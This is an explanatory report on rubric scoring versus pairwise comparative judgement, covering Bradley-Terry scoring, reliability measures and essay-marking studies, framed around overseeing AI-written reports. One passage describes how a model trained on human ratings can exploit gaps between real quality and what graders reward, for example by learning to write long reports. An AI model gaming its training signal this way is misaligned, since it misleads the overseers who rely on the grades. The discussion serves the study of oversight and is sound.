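# Pairwise Comparison and Rubric Scoring for Supervising AI: Cost, Reliability and Adaptive Pairing

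## Two ways to grade work that has no answer key

Rubric scoring and pairwise comparison are two ways to score work that has no answer key, such as an essay, a design portfolio or a report written by an AI system. In rubric scoring, a grader reads one piece and awards points against a written list of criteria. In pairwise comparison, a grader reads two pieces and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a score for every piece. Schools and exam boards have argued over the two methods for about twenty years. People who train and test AI systems now face the same choice, because much of what those systems produce has no answer key.

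Suppose a supervisor has five experts and a week to grade 100 AI-written reports on the safety of industrial processes. She could write a rubric that gives points for correct figures, covering the main hazards and other qualities, and have each expert score 20 reports once. At 15 minutes per report, the job takes 25 hours. Or she could show the experts two reports at a time and ask only which is better. A hundred reports make 4,950 possible pairs, too many to judge, but Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, give a rule of thumb of ten comparisons per item, or about 1,000 here. Each comparison involves two reports, so each report appears in about 20. At three minutes per comparison, the job takes 50 hours. (These times are invented, and real ones vary a good deal with the length of the work.) Both methods give her a score for each report, but the rubric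 also shows how the points were awarded, while the comparisons only record which report was chosen each time.

In this report, an item is a piece of work, and a grader is the person or model that judges it. In absolute grading, the grader scores each item on a fixed scale without comparing it to another. Graders do this using a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or levels, which exam boards call a mark scheme. The other method, pairwise comparison, is usually called comparative judgement.

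Her problem is a small instance of scalable oversight: supervising AI systems well when their work is too plentiful or too hard for people to check unaided. The problem of volume goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which treats oversight as a limited resource. A user could judge a result well after a few hours with it, but nobody can spend that long on every training example, so developers rely on quicker signals that track quality imperfectly. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) focuses on difficulty, where systems may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. The choice of grading method mainly affects the problem of volume. Both methods need a grader who can recognise good work on reading it, and extra comparisons or a longer rubric will not make up for a grader who lacks that knowledge. Even the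 problem of volume has had little study. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on how people could oversee AI work produced in bulk, such as the code from automated research.

### Agreeing and being right

Whichever method the supervisor picks, she wants to know whether other graders would have given similar scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between items rather than grading error. At a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variation is grading error. Validity is the extent to which the scores measure the quality she wants to measure.

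Graders can agree with each other without being accurate. Suppose reports A, B, C and D are 2, 4, 6 and 8 pages long and contain 0, 1, 3 and 5 false figures. Two experts who have no time to look anything up both treat length as a sign of thoroughness, so they both rank D first, then C, B and A. Their rankings correlate perfectly, but ranking the reports by accuracy would give the reverse order.

In a milder case from a real classroom subject, described in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022), students and teachers separately compared pupils' accounts of a chemistry experiment. The students' scores had a reliability of 0.893 and the teachers' 0.874, but the students rewarded factual recall and the teachers rewarded scientific explanation. Nobody could have learned that from either figure. With AI systems the error also compounds,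 because developers train on the grades. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a model trained on human approval can exploit any gap between what is good and what people rate highly, so a system trained on the two experts' rankings above would learn to write long reports.

### The argument for comparison

The argument starts from the inconsistency of human judgement. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), supposed that a specimen of handwriting makes a slightly different impression on the same person each time. The impressions scatter around a most common value, and that value is the specimen's place on a scale of excellence. Nobody can observe an impression. An experimenter can, however, count how often people prefer one specimen to another, and work back from the proportion to the distance between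 them. In the simplest version of the law, which assumes that impressions of every specimen scatter equally widely and independently of each other,

S(A) − S(B) = √2 × x(AB)

Here S(A) and S(B) are the positions of the two specimens, measured in standard deviations of that scatter, and x(AB) is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to A's share of wins. If A wins 84% of the time, x is about 1, so A sits about 1.4 units above B. The √2 appears because both impressions vary. Most exercises today use the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of this law.

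The calculation uses no answer key, which makes it attractive for work that lacks one. However, Thurstone acknowledged in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions are not proportions of correct judgements, "merely proportions of similar judgments".

Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, used this to argue against the way exam boards mark. He started from the psychologist Donald Laming's claim that "all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". A grader who holds an essay against the written description of a grade is really comparing it with other essays, remembered or imagined, which differ from one grader to the next. Pollitt proposed giving the grader a second real essay to compare it with. The grader's personal standard, strict or lenient, then applies to both essays and cancels out.

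Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, spells out the algebra, which Andrich had published in 1978. Write grader J's impression of items A and B as

D(JA) = S(A) − F(J) + e(JA)

D(JB) = S(B) − F(J) + e(JB)

where S is the quality of the item, F(J) the severity of the grader and e a random error. The grader's choice depends on the difference between the two impressions:

D(JA) − D(JB) = S(A) − S(B) + e(JA) − e(JB)

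When the same expert compares two reports, the expert's leniency or strictness, F(J), cancels out. Suppose report A deserves 6.5 out of 10 and report B deserves 5.5. A lenient expert who adds 1.5 to every score would give them 8 and 7, and a strict one who subtracts 1.5 would give them 5 and 4, so both prefer A. But if only one expert scores each report, and the lenient expert scores B while the strict one scores A, then B gets 7 and A gets 5, and the worse report ranks higher.

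Comparing two reports cancels out a grader's general severity, but no other difference between graders. If one expert penalises informal prose and another does not care, the penalty may apply to only one of the two reports and will then sway the first expert's choice. Bramley therefore requires that graders share, to some extent, one idea of what makes an item better. Marks can also be corrected for severity. Benton and Gallacher pointed out in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018) that if the supervisor assigns reports at random, she can estimate each expert's severity from the marks that expert gives and adjust for it, though exam boards tend not to.

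Pollitt separately objected to the rubric itself. A mark scheme breaks one large judgement into many small ones and adds up the points, and he saw no reason why the total should match an expert's verdict on the whole. He noted that when senior examiners meet to fix grade boundaries, they find scripts on the boundary mark that do not deserve the grade and scripts below it that do. He also thought that mark schemes distort exams, because question writers avoid questions that a few hundred markers could not score consistently.

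Advocates often add a broader psychological claim. researchED's *Comparative judgement* (2018) states that people are "very bad" at absolute judgements of every kind. Kelly and her co-authors checked the works cited for such claims and found less support than the citations suggest. Laming also called comparative judgements "little better than ordinal", and he concluded that exams should use only questions that markers can score objectively. Thurstone's specimens were things a person can take in at a glance. A grader comparing two long reports has to read one and then the other, and may end up judging each against a private standard, a possibility Bramley had already raised. These objections don't undermine the algebra, which only requires the grader's severity to stay constant during each comparison, but they do weaken the claim that comparison is valid because it comes naturally.

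### The argument for rubrics

Rubric scoring leaves a record of reasons. If report 37 gets 11 points out of 20, the supervisor can see that it lost four for an unsupported conclusion, and can ask a second expert whether that was fair. Kelly and her co-authors observe that in school exams, mark schemes and the monitoring of markers give students an audit trail and a route of appeal. Pollitt answered that a comparison system also stores every decision, and that an exam board could have a disputed script compared again, this time with scripts known to lie on a grade boundary. The critics reply that more comparisons do not show that anyone compared on proper grounds, and here they seem to be right. Knowing that report 37 lost 14 of its 20 comparisons gives its author nothing to correct or contest. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of AI-written legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) see the same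 difficulty in AI evaluation, where pooled preferences are hard to break down into criteria that others can audit or reuse.

A rubric also keeps the standard fixed. Comparison places items relative to one another, so if all 100 safety reports contain a dangerous error, one of them still finishes first, whereas a rubric with a line for dangerous errors would fail them all. A rubric score of 14 in March also means roughly what it means in June, provided the graders apply the criteria in the same way. Pollitt proposed giving comparison a fixed standard too, by mixing in scripts from earlier years so that the new scale lines up with the old. The supervisor could do the same with a few reference reports, but someone would still have to judge in absolute terms which of those are good enough.

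Adding a 101st report requires one more reading under a rubric, or about 20 more comparisons if she wants to place it as precisely as the rest. The rubric's advantage shrinks if she adds second readings to guard against a harsh or careless expert. Yang and colleagues note that rubrics also have the drawback of requiring experts to define quality in advance. Criteria fixed beforehand can miss merits that nobody anticipated. Graders are also prone to a halo effect, in which their overall impression of an item influences the points they give on each criterion.

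### From handwriting samples to web-based judging

Pollitt's *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012) dates marking to little more than two centuries ago and links its introduction to the growing number of university graduates during the industrial revolution. He assumes that examiners before then judged work as a whole.

Psychologists used Thurstone's method for decades to scale such things as attitudes and the seriousness of crimes. The heavy calculation limited its use. Thurstone called the labour of building a scale with his full equation "almost prohibitive", and Andrich's 1978 reformulation made the computing manageable. In the 1990s British exam boards began using paired comparison, but only to check whether a grade from one board meant the same as that grade from another. Typically ten to twenty senior examiners met for two days and compared scripts on paper. In 2004 Pollitt,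 who worked for the Cambridge exam board and had contributed to many of these studies, proposed replacing marks with comparisons. He thought scanning would make this feasible because several graders could view the same script on screen at once. His main concern was whether a board could get enough precision without excessive cost.

An exercise at Goldsmiths, University of London, showed how badly the method needed screens. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes six graders at a round table with 20 paper portfolios, each grader making 40 comparisons. Two graders soon needed the same portfolio, and the pile in the middle of the table got out of order. The resulting ranking still agreed well with an earlier one (a rank correlation of 0.89). The group then put the portfolios and the pairing software on the web in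 a project called e-scape, which ran until 2010. After that, a comparison exercise could include hundreds of items.

Exam boards have stayed cautious. *Comparative Judgement*, from the English exam board AQA, says the method is a useful research tool but takes too much time and too many resources to apply on a large scale. It adds that the board is not yet fully confident in using it for exams themselves.

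### The supervisor's decisions, in order

A supervisor first has to choose between comparison and a rubric. Jones and Davies think comparison is unlikely to help where graders can score items objectively, as in a spelling test, and recommend it for varied work that people judge as a whole. The choice also depends on the purpose of the grading. There is good reason to begin with a rubric if the supervisor must reject every report below a fixed standard, and to use comparison if the aim is to find the best ten of a hundred.

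If she uses pairwise comparison, she has to decide how many comparisons to collect. Jones and Davies cite multipliers of 5 to 17 comparisons per item, or 500 to 1,700 comparisons for 100 reports. At three minutes each, the high figure takes 60 more hours of expert time than the low one.

Next she chooses the pairs. She can draw them at random or use adaptive pairing, in which software uses the results so far to match reports of similar estimated quality. Adaptive pairing is meant to reduce the number of comparisons, but it can make reliability look higher than it is, and Jones and Davies advise drawing at random. She should therefore decide how to check reliability before the grading starts. A common way is to split the experts into two random groups, compute scores from each group separately and correlate the two sets of scores. This works only if each group has made enough comparisons to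 score every report.

The supervisor still has to choose the graders, who could be her five experts, a larger and less expert group, or a language model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects human oversight of very powerful systems to be too expensive to apply to every action, and describes the growing practice of delegating it to a cheaper AI judge. It also warns that cheap judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. With a model grader, 1,000 comparisons may cost very little, and the supervisor can have her experts grade a sample of the same pairs to check whether the model's choices match theirs.

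## Turning comparisons into scores and a reliability figure

When the supervisor's experts have finished their 1,000 comparisons, she could simply count wins. That would be unfair to a report that happened to meet strong opponents, and it would not tell her how far apart two reports are. The Bradley–Terry model handles both problems by giving every item a score, so that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that one item beats the other. If P is the chance that A beats B, then

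ln( P / (1 − P) ) = S(A) − S(B)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, S(A) and S(B) are the scores, and the unit is the logit. A gap of 0.69 logits means odds of 2 to 1, so A wins two comparisons out of three, and a gap of zero means an even chance. Solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(A) − S(B)))

The curve is logistic, whereas Thurstone's law uses the normal curve. As a result, odds multiply. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 4 to 1. Real graders may not behave like that, particularly if they value different things, and the model can represent such disagreement only as noise.

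### From wins to scores

Suppose the experts take four new reports, A to D, and compare each pair ten times. That makes 60 comparisons, and each report appears in 30 of them.

| Report | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Wins over D | Total wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 8 | 9 | 24 | 1.11 |
| B | 3 | – | 6 | 8 | 17 | 0.23 |
| C | 2 | 4 | – | 7 | 13 | −0.23 |
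| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 6 | −1.11 |

The fitted scores make every report's expected number of wins equal its actual number. For A, the score gaps give a 71% chance of beating B, 79% for C and 90% for D. Over ten comparisons with each, A's expected total is 24 wins, the same as its actual total.

Software finds these scores by repeated approximation. Jones and Davies describe a common procedure from a family that Hunter (2004) worked out in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. It uses each item's strength, which is e raised to the power of its score. Every report starts with a strength of 1. To update A, the software divides the number of A's comparisons with each opponent by the sum of their two strengths and adds up the results, which gives 10/2 + 10/2 + 10/2 = 15. It then divides A's wins by that total, giving 24/15 = 1.6. The same step gives D 6/15 = 0.4. A second round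 with the new strengths moves A to 1.89 and D to 0.31. The rounds continue until the strengths stop changing, when A is about 9.2 times as strong as D. The gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 9.2, which is 2.22.

Once the list of pairings is fixed, the model uses only the total number of wins from each report's results, so a surprising loss to D lowers A's score no more than a loss to B would. Adding 5 to every score would leave the gaps between them unchanged, so the convention is to set the average to zero.

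### Items that win every comparison

Now suppose A had won all 30 of its comparisons. Any finite score leaves each opponent some chance of winning, so A's expected wins always fall short of 30. Raising A's score therefore always improves the fit, and the calculation never settles on a value. A report that loses every comparison causes the same problem in the other direction. The problem also arises when a group of reports wins every comparison with the rest, because the results then put no upper limit on the gap between the two groups' scores. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, note that unbeaten and winless items are common, since most exercises have many items and few comparisons of each.

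The usual remedy is a penalty, a small adjustment that pulls extreme results towards the middle. The most common one comes from sirt, a free package for the statistical language R, which the widely used judging platform No More Marking also relies on. The manual page, *Extended Bradley-Terry Model*, gives the rule. With the default setting of 0.3, and M for the number of comparisons in which the item appears, it is

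adjusted wins = 0.3 + wins × (M − 0.6) / M

With 30 comparisons, 30 wins become 29.7 and 0 wins become 0.3, while 15 wins stay at 15. A's 24 wins in the table become 23.82, which would lower its score from 1.11 to about 1.07.

The adjustment is that slight for most items, but it determines the score of an unbeaten one. A report that wins 20 out of 20 against average opponents gets 4.2 logits under the default, and would get 5.3 if the setting were 0.1. The experts' choices show only that the report is well above its opponents. A supervisor who wants the ten best reports can accept this, but if she wants to know how much better the best one is, she should be wary of any figure for a report that never lost.

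Another penalty adds an imaginary item of average quality and credits every real item with a fraction of a win and an equal fraction of a loss against it. Hamilton and Tawn simulated exercises of 100 items with 20 comparisons per item. The default penalty and three alternatives all greatly reduced the bias in the scores when pairs were random, but the default did poorly under adaptive pairing. They complain that published studies are "frustratingly unclear" about which penalty, if any, the researchers used.

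### How much one comparison tells

Comparing two evenly matched reports is informative because either could win, but the supervisor learns almost nothing when an excellent report beats a terrible one. Statisticians measure the information in a comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first item wins.

| Gap between scores (logits) | Chance that the better item wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
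| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.67 | 66% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.07 |

A comparison gives less information as the gap between the two items' scores widens, though the drop is slow at first. A pair two-thirds of a logit apart is nearly as informative as an evenly matched pair, but at 2.5 logits it takes three or four comparisons to learn as much as from one comparison of equals. Wide gaps are common because the scores in a typical exercise have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 3.5 logits. Adaptive pairing is meant to avoid wasting comparisons on widely separated pairs.

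Information from separate comparisons adds up, and the total gives the standard error, the typical size of the error in an item's score:

SE = 1 / √( sum of p(1 − p) over the item's comparisons )

Twenty comparisons against equally strong opponents give 20 × 0.25 = 5 units of information and a standard error of 0.45 logits, while twenty against opponents 2.5 logits away give 1.4 units and a standard error of about 0.84 logits. Halving a standard error takes four times as many comparisons of the same kind.

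In the four-report example, the standard errors are 0.47 for A and D and 0.41 for B and C, whose opponents were closer to them in score on average. A's estimated score is 1.11, but even after 30 comparisons its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.0.

### Scale separation reliability

The supervisor now has a score and a standard error for every report, and she can combine them into one figure for the whole exercise. Each fitted score is the item's true score plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add:

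variance of fitted scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

She can calculate the first term directly; call it SD². She can estimate the last by averaging the squared standard errors, which gives the mean squared error, or MSE. Subtracting one from the other leaves an estimate of the true variance. Reliability is the true variance as a share of the whole, so

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

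This is the scale separation reliability (SSR), the figure that comparative judgement studies report most often. For the four reports, SD² is 0.85 and MSE is 0.19, so SSR = (0.85 − 0.19) / 0.85 = 0.78. An SSR of 0.7 is usually considered acceptable, 0.8 high and 0.9 very high.

The SSR depends heavily on the spread of the scores. If a flaw in the procedure stretched all four scores by a fifth, putting A at 1.33 and D at −1.33, SD² would rise to 1.23. The standard errors would also grow, because wider gaps imply less informative comparisons, but MSE would only reach 0.22. The SSR would therefore rise to 0.82, even though the experts had judged no better.

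*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022) uses simulations, where the true scores are known, to test how easily the spread goes wrong in ordinary use. The simulated exercises had 20 to 100 items and mostly random pairs. The standard errors became accurate after at most 25 comparisons per item on average. The variance of the scores needed between 24 and 119 to become accurate, depending on the number of items and their true spread, and with fewer than 24 it was likely to be too high. On average, the SSR came close to the true reliability even while the spread was still too large, and it usually erred on the low side. In a single exercise with few comparisons, though, it could still be too high.

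Those simulated graders all shared one view of quality, which real graders may not. The formula for the standard error treats every comparison as independent evidence. Suppose one expert dislikes bullet points and rejects report 37 for that reason all five times she sees it. The model counts five independent losses, although they all reflect the same opinion. This makes the standard errors too small and the SSR too high. Crompvoets and colleagues list disagreement of this kind, along with adaptive pairing and a true variance below 1, among the conditions under which the SSR may overstate reliability.

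The SSR also depends as much on the set of items as on the graders. With an MSE of 0.45, a varied set of reports with a variance of 4 has an SSR of 0.89, and a more uniform set with a variance of 1 has an SSR of 0.55. The same experts, grading just as carefully, can therefore get an SSR of 0.89 on a mixed batch and 0.55 on a batch of uniformly good work.

A single reliability figure for the whole set also does not establish that any particular ranking is correct. In the example, the SSR is 0.78, but A is 0.88 logits above B and the standard error of that gap is roughly 0.6, so the order of the top two is far from certain. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) suggests that reliability measures should address uncertainty about ranks more directly. A supervisor who must pick the ten best of a hundred reports would find such a measure more useful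 than an average over all of them.

### Split-halves reliability

Split-halves reliability is a more direct check than the SSR, which is calculated from the model. After all the grading is finished, the supervisor randomly splits the graders into two groups, fits the Bradley–Terry model to each group's comparisons, and correlates the two sets of scores. Because the result depends on which graders are in which group, she repeats this with new random groups, usually 100 times or more, and takes the median or mean correlation.

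The split has to be by grader, because splitting the items would discard every comparison between items in different halves. The expert who dislikes bullet points is then in only one group, so her personal taste lowers the correlation, whereas the SSR would not have reflected it.

The supervisor can split five experts into a group of two and a group of three in only ten ways. If each expert made 200 comparisons, the smaller group has 400, or eight per report, and the larger group has twelve per report. Scores based on eight comparisons are much noisier than the scores she will use, which draw on all twenty, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full set.

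The standard correction is the Spearman–Brown formula, which follows from the same division of variance as before. Let T be the true variance and E the error variance in one half. The two halves share T but have separate errors, so their correlation is r = T / (T + E). Pooling the halves doubles the evidence and cuts the error variance to E/2, so the reliability of the pooled scores is T / (T + E/2). Expressed in terms of r, that is

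corrected reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The formula turns a split-halves correlation of 0.70 into 1.4 / 1.7 = 0.82. It assumes that the two halves are equally good and that their errors are unrelated. Psychologists designed it for tests with many questions, so applying it to groups of graders is an approximation. *Scale Separation Reliability* (Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2017) points out that judging software often avoids sending out the same pair twice, so the pairs one expert sees depend on what the others have already seen. This dependence may make the halves agree too well.

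### How the two figures relate

Comparative judgement borrowed the SSR from Rasch measurement, a family of models that compare a person's ability with the difficulty of a test question. The algebra is almost the same, except that a second item replaces the question. Verhavert and colleagues did not think this similarity was enough to assume that the SSR meant the same thing in comparative judgement, so they compared it with split-halves correlations in 26 groups of graders. They concluded that the SSR was a good estimate of agreement between graders, though their standard was forgiving. Allowing for the small sample, the SSR of a full exercise could exceed its split-halves correlation by as much as 0.4. When they computed the SSR from only one half, which is a fairer comparison, the difference could still be 0.25 or 0.3 in either direction.

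In a later, larger analysis, *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) refitted the model to each of 101 datasets and recomputed both figures. They had asked the researchers behind 102 published papers for their original decisions, received data from 33 and gathered more by word of mouth. About three quarters of the datasets came from education, while others covered topics such as cold-brew coffee and the value of Brazilian cabinet posts.

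The SSR had a median of 0.91 and split-halves reliability a median of 0.79. Of the 101 datasets, 96 met the usual standard of 0.7 on the SSR, but only 68 met it on split-halves reliability. Part of the difference arises because split-halves reliability uses half the data. Correcting for this with the Spearman–Brown formula raises 0.79 to 0.88. In the 64 datasets that definitely had no adaptive pairing, the two figures had a correlation of 0.86. There were exceptions, including an exercise with nine novice graders that had an SSR of 0.76 and a split-halves reliability of 0.26. A supervisor who saw only the SSR would have accepted scores that another group of novices might well not have reproduced.

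To find a safer threshold, Kinnear and colleagues split the graders in each of the 64 datasets into two halves and compared the SSR of one half with the correlation between the halves. This mimics the position of a supervisor who has one group's results and wants to know whether a second group of the same size would agree. The correlation was above 0.7 in 32 of the 35 cases where the SSR was above 0.8, and in 25 of the 26 where it was above 0.85. They therefore advise researchers to require an SSR of 0.8, rather than the customary 0.7, as a sign of acceptable agreement between graders.

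Their SSR values are probably a little high. They computed the SSR as G² / (1 + G²), using the separation index G that sirt reports. That formula is correct if G is the spread of the true scores divided by the typical error, as Verhavert and colleagues define it, but sirt's code uses the spread of the fitted scores instead. If SD² is five times MSE, the standard formula given earlier yields 0.80 and theirs yields 0.83. The lowest SSR among the 101 datasets, 0.51, fits this explanation, because their formula stays above 0.5 whenever the standard one is above zero. If so, their threshold of 0.8 corresponds to 0.75 on the standard formula, and their median of 0.91 to 0.90. Their advice still holds, since a supervisor who requires 0.8 on the standard formula is being slightly stricter than their evidence requires.

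They consider the SSR enough by itself for most purposes, but also recommend split-halves reliability when someone applies the method in a new way, for example to items that graders may find hard to judge. Long technical reports by AI systems seem to qualify, though the supervisor would preferably have more than five experts to split into two groups.

### Why an SSR cannot be set beside agreement between markers

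Suppose the supervisor tries both methods on the same reports. The comparisons have an SSR of 0.85, and the scores of two experts who rated every report with the rubric have a correlation of 0.60. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that comparison is much more reliable.

The correlation of 0.60 is an estimate of the reliability of one expert's scores. The SSR belongs to scores that pool many judgements. In an experiment with 150 exam essays by Benton and Gallacher, for instance, each essay's comparison score rested on about 13 judgements, while in ordinary marking an essay typically gets one. Pooling raises reliability under any method. *CoEval* (2026), a system that ranks language models using a panel of model graders, gives the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula for k graders whose average correlation is r:

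reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging five rubric scores with a correlation of 0.60 gives a reliability of 0.88, slightly above the SSR. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) estimated the reliability of real coherence ratings at 0.56 for a single expert and 0.79 for the average of three. Because reliability depends on the number of graders, the supervisor would need to compare the two methods using equal amounts of grading, ideally measured by total time.

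The two methods' reliability coefficients would still be hard to compare because, as Benton and Gallacher observe, a coefficient depends on the scale of the scores, and the methods use different scales. Rubric marks stop at zero and at the maximum, while logits have no limits and spread out the items at the extremes. A correlation between markers also ignores severity, so it stays the same if one expert gives every report three points fewer than the other. The rubric's 0.60 therefore leaves out differences in severity, an error that comparison largely avoids. In their own test of the two methods, Benton and Gallacher instead checked how well each method's ranking of the essays matched the same pupils' results in other English assessments.

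## Which method gives better scores for the same grading time

Suppose the supervisor's five experts have 25 hours between them. That is enough to score all 100 reports once with the rubric, at 15 minutes each, or to make 500 comparisons, at three minutes each. She wants to know which method will give scores closer to the reports' real quality. To find out, someone has to grade the same kind of work both ways, time the graders, and check both sets of scores against independent evidence.

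Few researchers have tested this fully. With school essays, marking each essay two or three times has usually predicted pupils' other results as well as comparison did, in less time. In a large test on AI-written legal work, comparison did far better than rubric scoring, but much of its lead seems to come from the particular rubrics used and the length of the outputs.

### 150 essays, marked and compared

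Benton and Gallacher's 150 essays came from the English language GCSE, an exam that pupils take at 16. They averaged about 500 words and were worth up to 40 marks. Seventeen examiners had marked every essay on paper. A separate group of 16 had compared essays on screen in random pairs, with each essay appearing in 13.4 comparisons on average. Another 18 had used adaptive pairing.

As an outside check, Benton and Gallacher compared the essay scores with the same pupils' English coursework marks and English literature GCSE results. Neither measures only writing, but pupils who write well should tend to do well in both, and random error in the essay scores will weaken the correlation. They used rank correlations, which avoid the problem of different scales.

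The software recorded an average of 3.5 minutes per comparison, or 1.75 minutes for each essay in the pair. The marking time is less certain. Examiners estimated from memory how long they had spent on a script containing this essay and a shorter one. Benton and Gallacher took 11 minutes as typical and attributed about 7 to the essay. (Dividing the 11 minutes in proportion to the available marks would give 8.)

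| Method | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature GCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One mark, adjusted | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two marks | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Random comparison | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| Average of 17 marks | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

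The adjustment subtracts each examiner's average mark from every mark they gave, then divides by the spread of their marks. This puts all examiners on the same scale, whether they are strict or lenient and whether they use the whole mark range or stay near the middle.

Random comparison clearly beat one unadjusted mark but took more than three times as long. Adjusting the single marks closed almost half of the gap without adding grading time. Two adjusted marks took 14 minutes and did at least as well as random comparison, which took 23.5. Adaptive pairing did no better than one adjusted mark, although its scale separation reliability (SSR) was 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs.

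With about 125 pupils, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so small differences between rows mean little. The difference in time is more certain. Even if a mark actually took 8 minutes, two marks would take 16, and they would take as long as comparison only if each took nearly 12.

There is little sign that comparison captured any quality that the mark scheme missed. The comparison scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks. Random error in the comparison scores would have limited that correlation to about 0.85 even if both methods measured exactly the same thing. The examiners who compared essays also didn't favour long ones more than the markers did.

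### Where the gain came from

Comparison differs from ordinary marking in three ways at once. Each essay gets many judgements, a statistical model combines them, and the grader sees two essays side by side. To find out whether the last of these matters, Benton and Gallacher rebuilt the whole comparison exercise out of marks:

1. They took one line from the record of random comparisons, for example the first grader's comparison of essays 131 and 20.
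2. They looked up the marks that the first of the 17 markers had given those two essays.
3. They counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, and picked a winner at random if the marks were equal.
4. They did the same for every other line, always matching one grader to one marker.
5. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results, as they would for real comparisons.

The rebuilt exercise used the same pairs, the same number of judgements and the same statistical model, but each marker had judged every essay separately against the mark scheme instead of comparing two directly. Marker severity still cancelled out, because both marks in a pair came from the same marker. If seeing two essays together improved people's judgement, the real comparisons should have predicted the pupils' other results better. They predicted coursework slightly better (0.572 against 0.562) but literature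 worse (0.611 against 0.650). Benton and Gallacher concluded that there is "nothing magical about placing two essays next to each other". The gain over single marking came from the number of judgements and the way the model combined them.

The result still leaves comparison with one advantage, speed. The rebuilt exercise used 93.8 minutes of marking per essay, while the real one took 23.5. Examiners who only had to pick the better essay chose about as well in a quarter of the time. Some of that advantage may come from experience, since they had marked this exam before and the 17 markers had not.

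The table also gives some evidence against comparison. The rebuilt exercise used about 13 marks per essay and reached 0.562 and 0.650, whereas a plain average of 17 marks reached 0.660 and 0.740. The four extra marks can't explain much of that difference, so most of it must come from turning marks into wins and losses, which treats 35 against 12 the same as 24 against 23. If graders can use a scale consistently, having them only name a winner loses information.

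### Making marks cheaper

If the number of judgements matters so much, exam boards could look for a quicker way to mark. Walland and Benton (2026) tried one on GCSE English essays in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. Under the usual mark scheme, an examiner decides which level of performance an essay has reached, then chooses a mark within that level. In the study, examiners skipped the second step and gave each essay only a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and another from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. The two levels added up to a score out of ten.

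Five examiners marked each of 150 essays this way. Examiners from the same group compared a second set of 150 essays in random pairs. The study checked the scores against the pupils' marks for an essay in another paper of the same exam. Each levels-only mark took 3.13 minutes and each comparison took 3.65 minutes, as timed by software. A full mark took 8.92 minutes, according to records from the live exam.

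| Method | Minutes per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full mark | 8.9 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| One levels-only mark | 3.1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Three levels-only marks | 9.4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Five levels-only marks | 15.7 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 6 comparisons per essay | 11.0 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 10 comparisons per essay | 18.3 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 18.7 comparisons per essay | 34.1 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

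One levels-only mark predicted the other essay about as well as a full mark (a correlation of 0.62 against 0.63 for the same essays) in roughly a third of the time. The minutes examiners usually spend choosing between, say, 14 and 15 seem to have hardly improved the prediction. Three levels-only marks took about as long as one full mark and raised the correlation to 0.71. Comparison took 18 minutes to reach the same figure.

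The evidence only weakly favours levels-only marking over comparison. Walland and Benton gave each method its own set of essays, so that nobody would speed up by recognising one, and this made small differences hard to detect. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, and they caution that the reliability figures come from different scales. Still, the result agrees with the earlier experiment, and it suggests that the supervisor has a third option, which is to write a short rubric with a few broad levels and have two or three experts apply it to every report.

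Examiners also ranked essays in packs of ten. A pack took 30.6 minutes, and the correlation never rose above 0.64. The essays used for ranking also had the lowest correlation for full marks, so the sample may have put ranking at a disadvantage.

### When the clock seems to favour comparison

In other studies, comparison's apparent advantage disappears once time is measured per finished score. Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, recorded 94 seconds per comparison and 119 seconds per rubric score. Comparison scores also had a slightly higher correlation with a multiple-choice writing test. But each essay had to appear in about nine comparisons to bring reliability above 0.80. Since two essays share each comparison, this takes about seven minutes per essay, enough time for three or four rubric scores.

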